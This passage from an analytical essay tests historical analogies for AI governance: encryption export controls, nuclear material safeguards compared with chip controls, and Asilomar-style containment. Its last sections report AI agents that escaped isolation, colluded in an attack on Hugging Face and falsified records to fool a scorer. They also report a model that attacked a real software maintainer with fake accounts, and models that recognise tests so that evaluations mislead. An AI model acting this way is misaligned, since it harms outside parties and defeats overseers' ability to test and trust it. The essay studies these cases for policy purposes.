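Somebody challenged the Pearl Harbor analogy in 1962, while hardly anybody challenged the swine flu analogy in 1976, but this contrast is smaller than it first seems. Tierney finds that the advisers in 1962 never examined the ethics of Pearl Harbor closely and treated it as a byword for wickedness. He thinks the planned air strike was not morally comparable to it. He also concludes that the analogy was enough on its own to rule out a strike without warning. It was not the only argument for a blockade, since Kennedy told members of Congress that an air strike might destroy only half the missiles. The analogy changed a decision that turned out well, but this is weak evidence that careful comparison produced the good outcome.

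### Walton's critical questions

Neustadt and May wrote for officials in a hurry. Argumentation theorists, who study how people argue and when an argument deserves acceptance, have produced a shorter checklist. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno attach three critical questions to any argument that carries a claim over from one case to a similar one:

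1. Are there differences between the two cases that would tend to undermine the force of the similarity?
2. Is the claim actually true in the first case?
3. Is there a third case that is also similar to the first, but in which the claim is false?

Walton holds that such an argument supports its conclusion only provisionally. If a critic asks one of these questions, the advocate has to answer it or give up the conclusion for the time being.

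The second and third questions add to Neustadt and May's worksheet, which compares only two cases and takes the first one as given. Asking the third question in 1976 would have brought up the 1920s, when experts believed a swine-type virus was still infecting people but the disease was mild. Committee members knew this, but none was willing to argue that the new virus would be mild too. The first question is less helpful because it gives no way to recognise a difference that undermines an argument. Bartha's model provides one, which is to check each difference against the mechanism.

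Answering the third question for the argument about uranium and chips means finding another technology that governments tried and failed to control, which requires a wider set of precedents.

### Vermeer's comparison of four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), by Michael Vermeer of the American research organisation RAND, compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them, and partly because they differ from one another.

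The report considers what resources a developer needs, whether the main uses are public or private, how serious the security risks are and whether people agree on them. It also asks whether there are physical assets that somebody can control, whether the people involved share enough interests to make rules together, and whether public or private bodies are better placed to govern. Its central table covers four characteristics:

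| | Dangerous? | Both civilian and military uses? | Hard for new developers to enter? | Physical assets to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

AI does not appear in the table. Vermeer thinks AI is too varied for a single set of answers and that the answers will depend on how it develops. Several entries also depend on the period they describe. The internet gets a "no" for risk because its designers foresaw little danger to life or national security, although such dangers appeared later. The entries for genetic engineering describe the period around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons out of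 those entries, so the table lists genetic engineering as having no military use.

Encryption is the kind of counterexample that Walton's third question is meant to find. Like nuclear technology, it had military importance, and the US government tried to stop it from spreading. In the 1970s, academics invented a method that made strong encryption practical for businesses. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the government to stop funding such research. For about two decades, the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones. But online commerce increasingly needed strong encryption, and American firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, and the government removed most of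 the controls within a few years.

According to Vermeer, the export controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but motivated users still got it. The controls also did lasting damage because engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. Researchers were still finding security holes connected with this practice in 2023.

Vermeer's conclusions are conditional:

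- **AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor.** Parts of nuclear governance may be useful, possibly including an "IAEA for AI" if all parties agree on the need to reduce certain risks.
- **AI poses minimal risks.** Governments can follow the example of the internet by funding research and leaving most standards to private bodies.
- **AI is dangerous but easy to develop.** Aggressive controls may fail as they did for encryption, and rules that researchers agree on among themselves, as in genetic engineering, may work better.

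Using the three scenarios is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles most, because they show a reader what to find out. But they omit AI that is dangerous and expensive to develop but has no physical asset worth controlling. Danger, high development cost and controllable assets can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. The first scenario covers the one with all three, the second covers the four in which AI is not dangerous, and the third covers the two in which it is dangerous and cheap to develop. A model that is expensive to train and then leaks could be the missing case, since controls on training would come too late.

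Vermeer lists likenesses and differences for each technology but does not usually trace how a characteristic produced an outcome. For controllable assets, the internet is marked "yes" and encryption "no", although both run on computer hardware. This is apparently because governments gained some control over the internet through its equipment but little over encryption. If so, the entries partly record the outcome they are supposed to help explain.

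Vermeer published the report on 19 August 2024, and events have overtaken some of what it says about AI:

- It presents President Biden's executive order of 2023 as a leading example of American action on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- It says that public bodies did not yet lead AI governance in the United States. Federal law may still fit that description, but California has had binding rules for developers of the most advanced models since January 2026.
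- It says that descriptions of catastrophe from AI lack the detail and rigour of those about nuclear war. That is now less true of one part of the problem, the loss of control over AI agents, because investigators can study the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

The report also says that AI developers promptly ignored a 2023 call to pause the largest experiments, even though many of them had signed it. Vermeer infers that a moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, but adds that this could change if an incident made the public starkly aware of them. The failure of the 2023 call is therefore poor evidence about calls made after July 2026.

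### A combined procedure

Each of these methods covers part of an audit. The following procedure combines them with the theories of analogy behind them, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **State the lesson** as a single claim about what a measure achieved and would achieve again.
2. **Write out the mechanism** in the precedent, step by step. Mark each step as known, unclear or presumed, and look for a similar case that turned out differently.
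3. **List the conditions** that each step needed, including anything that had to be absent.
4. **Mark each condition** as holding, failing or unknown for AI.
5. **Search separately for features of AI that have no counterpart** in the precedent, starting from a description of AI with the precedent out of sight.
6. **Record the effect of each difference.** It may weaken, strengthen or reverse the lesson, or have no bearing on it. Note also whether policy could change it.
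7. **Give a dated verdict** and say what evidence would alter it, and to what.

| Step | Where it comes from | The error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lesson | Qadri and colleagues' demand that people say which property they are comparing | Arguing about whether two technologies are alike in general |
| 2. Mechanism | Hesse and Bartha on causes; Neustadt and May's three lists; Walton's second and third questions | Relying on a familiar but mistaken story, or on a single case |
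| 3. Conditions | Bartha's critical factors | Counting differences that have no bearing on the outcome |
| 4. Marking | Bartha's answers of yes, no and unknown | Treating ignorance as a match |
| 5. Separate search | Gentner and Markman's experiments on listing differences | Overlooking nonalignable differences |
| 6. Effects | Lee and Holyoak on preventive causes; Sastry and colleagues on export controls that backfire; Qadri and colleagues on structural and contingent consequences | Assuming that every difference counts against the lesson, or that none can be changed |
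| 7. Verdict | Alexander's question | Keeping a conclusion after the facts have changed |

As an example of how the steps work, suppose somebody argues that export controls on advanced AI models would fail because export controls on encryption failed.

The claim needs narrowing at once, since the controls probably did slow the spread of strong encryption. A more defensible lesson is that export controls do not keep a digital product from determined users abroad. The mechanism has roughly four steps, and all but the last seem well established:

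| Step in the precedent | Condition | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| People copied and shared the software | Users can get hold of the product itself | Holds for models whose developers publish the weights; fails for models that companies keep on their own servers, unless somebody steals them |
| Foreign firms sold their own versions | Competitors abroad can build an equivalent | Holds in part, because developers in several countries build strong models |
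| Users ran the software on ordinary computers | The product needs no scarce equipment | Fails for the largest models; holds for many small ones |
| Business opposition and court cases wore the controls down | Companies lose sales, and courts protect code as speech | Unknown how far courts would protect model weights |

The separate search shows that a company can sell the use of an AI model over the internet without handing over the model, whereas people who wanted private messages needed the encryption software on their own machines. This difference weakens the lesson from encryption. It can also be changed by policy, because a government could restrict or encourage the publication of model weights.

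Another difference could reverse a related lesson. Export-grade encryption, the weaker version sold abroad, made its users less safe because a weak code is easier to break. An export version of an AI model without, say, detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens might make people safer, if developers could remove the knowledge reliably. Removing it could also leave foreign defenders with poorer tools, so the auditor should mark this difference as a possible reversal and find out what else would be lost.

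As of December 2026, the verdict would be to amend the lesson: export controls are unlikely to keep published models from determined users, but the history of encryption is weak evidence about models that stay on a company's servers. If weights were regularly stolen, the lesson would also apply to those models. If ordinary computers could run the largest models, one of the conditions that now fails would hold. A court ruling on whether weights count as speech would settle the condition that is still unknown.

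## Material chokepoints in nuclear control and in AI

Supporters of chip controls usually argue from nuclear history that controlling a scarce physical input limits who can build a dangerous technology. People use that argument to support at least three policies. A government might restrict chips to slow its rivals, several governments might count chips to check that all of them are keeping an agreement, or they might hope to keep the most dangerous AI systems out of most hands permanently. Some proposals combine these aims. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from states that stayed out. Nuclear history could support one aim and not another, so an audit needs to judge each one separately.

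### How control of fissile material works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants typically raise that share to about 4 per cent for power stations, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the spent fuel. A government that runs such plants for electricity could secretly remove material or enrich uranium further at a hidden site.

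Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check these declarations. They measure the material, compare each plant with its declared layout and use surveillance equipment. They rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared plants.

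The IAEA's unit for this work is the "significant quantity". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's definition, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. A table from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists it as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, which needs more processing before it could be used in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

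Some critics think these amounts are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If the critics are right, a government could divert enough material for a bomb and still stay below the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

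The mechanism has five steps, and the record supports some of them much better than others:

| Step | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Every nuclear-armed state has had to make or obtain one of them | Known |
| Making either takes large plants that outsiders can find | Inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria | Presumed, and sometimes false |
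| Inspectors can count the material | No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a declared plant under full safeguards | Known |
| Inspectors would notice a loss in time | Critics dispute the amounts | Unclear |
| Other governments act on the warning | Inspectors found that North Korea had understated its plutonium, but diplomacy failed and it later built the bomb | Unclear |

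Counting seems to have worked so well that cheats avoided the places where inspectors counted. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to its declared facilities, and the world learned how close Iraq had come to a weapon only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. According to Baker, the negotiators who designed the inspections had probably assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants and that most countries could not build a complete set of them. After Iraq, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under the protocol, although few have tested it.

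Material controls only partly explain why so few countries have the bomb. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that two dozen countries keep some capacity to build one as a hedge. In his view, most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. He credits alliances, sanctions, the threat of force and a growing norm, as well as inspections and export controls. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had resisted making a bomb once it was able to, but dozens have since.

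If Robichaud is right, controlling fissile material made the bomb slower, costlier and riskier to build. This gave the other pressures time to work, but control of the material did not by itself determine who got the bomb. Any lesson drawn for AI should be equally limited.

### Chips as a scarce and countable input

Chips meet the condition of scarce supply better than nuclear equipment does. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?*. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. This strengthens the lesson from nuclear control, because governments need the cooperation of fewer companies and countries.

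A leading developer also needs an enormous number of chips. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) report that the computing used to train leading systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, doubling every five and a half months. In 2023, Baker described AI development as relying on thousands of specialised chips. Developers now plan data centres that draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, uses one to two kilowatts, such a site would hold 500,000 to a million chips.

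A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is also hard to know what is going on inside. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, and IAEA inspectors found some at three sites in Iran, which the government struggled to explain. A data centre releases nothing comparable, so someone who finds one through satellite pictures or electricity records still can't tell whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Sastry and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the level of enrichment reveals a good deal about what uranium is for, whereas a highly capable model has many possible uses.

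Inspectors could count AI chips, but they would not know how many were too many. The closest thing in AI law to the nuclear "significant quantity" is a threshold on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American reporting rule set the threshold at 10²⁶, but the government has revoked it.

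Dividing the European threshold by the work one chip can do gives a number of chips:

N = C / (r × u × t)

C is the total number of operations, r is the chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the training run in seconds. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose it averages 40 per cent of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

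N = 10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900 chips

A developer willing to take 1,000 days could manage with 290 chips. More importantly, any estimate of the chips needed goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, about 320 chips would be enough after two years. Faster chips would lower the number further. The IAEA, by contrast, can use the same figure for plutonium for decades.

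The importance of the chip smuggling that Kahn and Horowitz describe depends partly on the buyer's aim. By the same calculation, 3,000 smuggled chips would be enough for a training run at the European threshold, but less than 1 per cent of a site with 500,000. They would do little for a country trying to overtake the leaders, but could do a lot for a group content with what the best models could do a few years ago.

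Sastry and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2024 between matching an existing model, which takes less computing each year, and building the next record-breaking one, which takes more. They noted that a dollar also buys more computing every year, and that developers may learn to split a training run among several smaller sites. They concluded that chip controls would gradually become less effective at restricting access to any fixed level of ability, but could still restrict the leading developers for as long as bigger training runs produced better models.

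The last condition is that governments have enough time to respond. Nuclear inspectors try to raise the alarm before a government can turn missing material into a weapon. For AI, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country outside an agreement that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest build of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site is twelve months. Governments would therefore have months to respond if they noticed the chips or the construction straight away.

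### What AI has and uranium lacks

A separate search for features unique to AI turns up several, most importantly that people can copy a trained model and run it with far less computing than training required. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues urged governments to act before the weights of highly capable models became widely available.

Those weights are now widely available, and several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights are private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a closed model first reaches a score to when an open-weight model matches it. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. *How Far Behind the Frontier are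 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
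| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Open models lag further on private tests, which suggests that public test scores overstate their ability, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests. Even so, every estimate of the lag is under a year. Some signs suggest that the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. That trend may not last. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)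 suggests that developers of closed models could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on feedback from their users.

These models already have abilities that governments worry about. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in one test. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

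Computing at the time of use has no close nuclear counterpart either. A developer can get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training takes only 10²⁴ because the model does more work on each question. A rule that covers only training would miss this. But the extra work still needs chips, so the difference weakens training thresholds more than chip controls.

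Two other features of chips favour control. Engineers could build a chip that slows down or stops unless its digital licence is regularly renewed, whereas nobody can disable uranium remotely. Sastry and colleagues describe this option and warn against using it lightly, since a hostile government, or an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, might take control of the mechanism. Chips also go out of date. Plutonium from the 1960s is still usable in a bomb, but a stock of old chips becomes less useful each year to a developer who wants to build the leading model, so a country that cannot buy new ones will fall behind even if it has a large stockpile.

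The same difference can help one policy and defeat another:

| Difference from the nuclear case | Slowing rivals | Verifying an agreement | Preventing spread permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer suppliers | Strengthens | Strengthens | Strengthens, while it lasts |
| Leading models need more chips each year | Strengthens | Strengthens | No bearing |
| Any given ability needs fewer chips each year | Weakens slightly | Weakens | Removes a step |
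| People can copy trained models | Weakens | Weakens slightly | Removes a step |
| No radiation or telltale particles | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Chips could need a renewable licence | Strengthens, if secure | Strengthens, if secure | Weak effect |

Policy could change some of these entries. For example, governments could restrict the publication of weights, though Mozilla says the US government debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it.

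### Slowing rivals at the frontier

Heim and colleagues think computing power is unusually practical to govern, and for this purpose the conditions mostly hold. A rival that wants to build the world's best model needs hundreds of thousands of current chips, which come from a handful of companies, and smuggling can't easily make up a shortfall.

The likely gain from export controls is a matter of months. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That figure does not measure the effect of the controls, since nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Chinese developers might have caught up, or the gap might be about the same for reasons unrelated to chips. Test scores also miss part of the controls' effect, because a country short of chips may be able to train one excellent model but not run enough copies of it for its companies and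 armed forces.

A leading country can also misjudge its advantage. In 1949 an American intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. A government that counts on a seven-month lead could make the same mistake, especially if its rival doesn't publish its best work.

As of December 2026, the verdict is to amend the lesson from nuclear control. Controlling advanced chips can probably delay a rival, though nobody has measured by how much, and it gives the rival a reason to build its own supply chain. A complete supply chain beyond the reach of the controls, or a way to build leading models with few chips, would be grounds for dropping the lesson. The case for the controls would be stronger if the gap between the two sides widened while both kept using similar methods.

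### Verifying an agreement among large developers

If the United States, China and a few other countries agreed to limit their largest training runs, they would need to check that nobody was secretly using a very large number of chips, but they would not need to find every chip in the world.

Baker is cautiously optimistic that governments would accept inspections of AI chips, because they have already accepted intrusive nuclear verification. Nearly all of them told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, and under a later treaty inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. First, though, engineers would need an affordable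 way to check what chips had done without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen quickly, as they did with nuclear inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

Some facts have changed in Baker's favour since 2023. The largest sites are much bigger, so they are harder to hide. Baker also listed as a disadvantage that many of AI's dangers were speculative, while those of nuclear weapons had been demonstrated. AI's dangers are less speculative now. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated.

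Seeing what chips are doing remains a technical problem. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use. Fifteen use technology that companies already sell, but none is adequate against a well-equipped government that runs the models itself and wants to cheat. Finke adds that a fixed limit on computing would not halt progress, because developers would keep improving their data and methods. The parties might have to lower the limit repeatedly to keep the same protection, and each change would need a new negotiation.

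Politics may be a bigger obstacle. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricted countries that did not have the bomb, whereas an AI agreement would restrict the countries leading in AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, in work that Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the United States and China see AI that way yet.

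Nuclear history therefore supports only the half of this lesson that says inspectors could count chips at large declared sites. An auditor can keep that half, but should leave undecided whether inspectors could tell what the chips were doing. Iraq's programme shows that inspectors can miss undeclared sites, but a secret data centre would have to be very large to break an agreement about the biggest training runs. A trial could settle much of the technical question. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment to show that instruments could measure nuclear tests, and Sastry and colleagues propose similar pilot studies for computing. If inspectors could reliably catch a planted violation at a working data centre without learning the owner's secrets, the auditor could keep the whole lesson.

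### Preventing spread permanently

Keeping a dangerous ability from most people forever depends on two conditions that AI does not meet. First, the ability must keep requiring a scarce input, but the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Second, everyone who wants the ability must have to produce it themselves, but people can download a finished model. Either difference alone would be a critical disanalogy.

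Uren thinks this has already happened with hacking. In his view, the Five Eyes agencies no longer believe governments can confine powerful offensive skills to well-meaning users, and he agrees. Sastry and colleagues, who are leading supporters of chip controls, expect the controls to delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it permanently, and they want governments to use the delay to build defences. For instance, the company or country with the most computing power could use its best models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models learned to exploit them.

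Even if chips behaved exactly like uranium, the nuclear precedent would not justify the hope of controlling AI through a material chokepoint. Pakistan and North Korea both built the bomb despite the controls, and Robichaud thinks a careful, patient cheat would probably succeed. Most governments' reluctance to try has lasted, but it is much harder to reproduce for a technology that individuals can use and that has so many peaceful applications.

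The verdict is to drop the lesson. It might apply again to future abilities if developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models and protected them from theft, and if the computing needed for a given level of ability also stopped falling. Neither change would recall the models that people have already downloaded.

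## Agency and the precedent of contained organisms

Some proposals would let developers build a dangerous technology but keep it contained until they know how it behaves, whereas controls on uranium and chips limit who can build it. Supporters of containment often cite genetic engineering. In 1975 biologists agreed to start with strict precautions and relax them as evidence came in, and no known disaster followed. Much of that evidence came from tests on bacteria, which don't react to being tested, but some AI systems may. An auditor working through the facts of the 1975 case could easily miss this difference, because the bacteria have no corresponding feature.

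### A working definition of agency

For this audit, a system has agency to the extent that it does three things:

- It selects actions toward a goal.
- It adjusts to obstacles, for example by trying another route.
- It responds to being observed, or to signs that somebody may be observing it.

Many definitions include only the first two. The third matters here because people decide how far to trust a contained system by watching it. All three are matters of degree, and people can judge them from a system's behavior.

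Automation alone is not enough for agency. A thermostat works toward a set temperature, but if the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal. Self-replication is also separate from agency, since a bacterium copies itself without choosing to, and an AI agent can pursue a goal without copying itself. Agency in this sense also does not require consciousness. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly calls AI a new actor in society because of what AI systems do, and leaves open whether they have experiences or moral status.

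### What the biologists agreed at Asilomar

By the early 1970s, researchers could join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of this work. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar to decide whether and how to resume it.

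Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, summarise the agreement. Researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The standards should be stricter at the beginning and change as methods improved and people learned more. There were four levels:

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
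|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazards accurately and expect very little danger | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological damage | Safety cabinets, gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria |
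| High | The disease or damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Berg and colleagues recommended that researchers defer some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. For the rest, they relied mainly on biological barriers, meaning bacteria that could not survive in nature and DNA carriers that could grow only in particular hosts. They insisted that anyone relying on such "disarmed" organisms test them rigorously first.

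Nearly everybody at the meeting accepted the principle of containment, but their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would have accepted. Attendance was by invitation, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The 155 participants were mostly scientists who did such research, planned to do it or could advise on its hazards, along with 21 journalists.

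In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed chemicals it could get only in a laboratory. The NIH standard for such strains was that no more than one bacterium in 100 million should perpetuate the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began loosening its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments.

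Test results were probably not the only reason the NIH relaxed its rules. Biologists wanted to get on with their work, and many had lobbied against stricter laws that Congress was considering. But the tests did give the NIH a good reason, and people want to repeat that part of the story with AI.

### The hidden condition

The lesson from Asilomar depends on the contained thing not behaving differently because it is being tested, a condition nobody had to state in 1975.

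Tests on bacteria can mislead too, because a laboratory dish is a poor substitute for a human gut. Researchers can correct this by making the test more realistic, and the bacteria do nothing to defeat them. A system that recognises tests creates a harder problem, because more tests of the same kind may add almost nothing. If p is the chance that a system is dangerous, m is the chance that a dangerous system would pass, and harmless systems always pass, then after a pass:

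Chance of danger = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20 per cent and the test catches nine out of ten dangerous systems that behave naturally. Now suppose instead that there is an 80 per cent chance that a dangerous system can recognise this kind of test, and that it behaves well whenever it does. These figures are invented, but they show how much the condition matters:

| | Chance of danger after one pass | After two passes |
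|---|---|---|
| The system never recognises tests | 2.4 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| An 80 per cent chance that it recognises this kind of test | 17.0 per cent | 16.7 per cent |

In the top row, two passes would justify relaxing some precautions. In the bottom row, they leave the risk almost where it started.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts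 include each agent's chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Investigators rely largely on these notes when they report that agents "believed" something.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to make a forbidden answer seem legitimate. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of which were small trials as far as the investigators could tell.

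The agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up, so they were adapting to what they thought the examiner would look at. This is agency in all three senses. It also undermines the assumption that isolation will hold during testing, because these agents looked for ways around their isolation. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task.

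In the cases that the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people, and made little effort to disguise their notes, so the incident does not show that they behaved well when watched and badly otherwise. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model involved, and relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the material. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

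### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

The same month, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its notes, the model often described the maintainer as a simulated character.

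Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model had made an honest mistake. They replayed the incident in a simulation and added statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet with 16 statements it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

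Interviewing the model was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved. Biologists testing whether a strain survives in the gut don't have this problem, because they don't rely on self-reports.

The team also placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and two other models in 7 or 8 per cent. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. If AI followed the Asilomar pattern, a fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent or less would be a reason to relax containment.

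But the newer models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Their reading of the transcripts suggests that models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, but they did not show that recognition caused the good behaviour.

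Suspicion can also bias the results in the other direction. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation might attack more readily than it would in real life. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate could be too high. Testers therefore can't correct the figures by adding a fixed margin.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one laboratory exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent in a closed test environment that identified the organisation testing it and inferred who its operator was. However, Souly, Kirk and colleagues'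 *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models and confirmed none, which is reassuring only if the models had not recognised the test.

### What remains of the Asilomar lesson

| Step in the precedent | Condition | Advanced AI |
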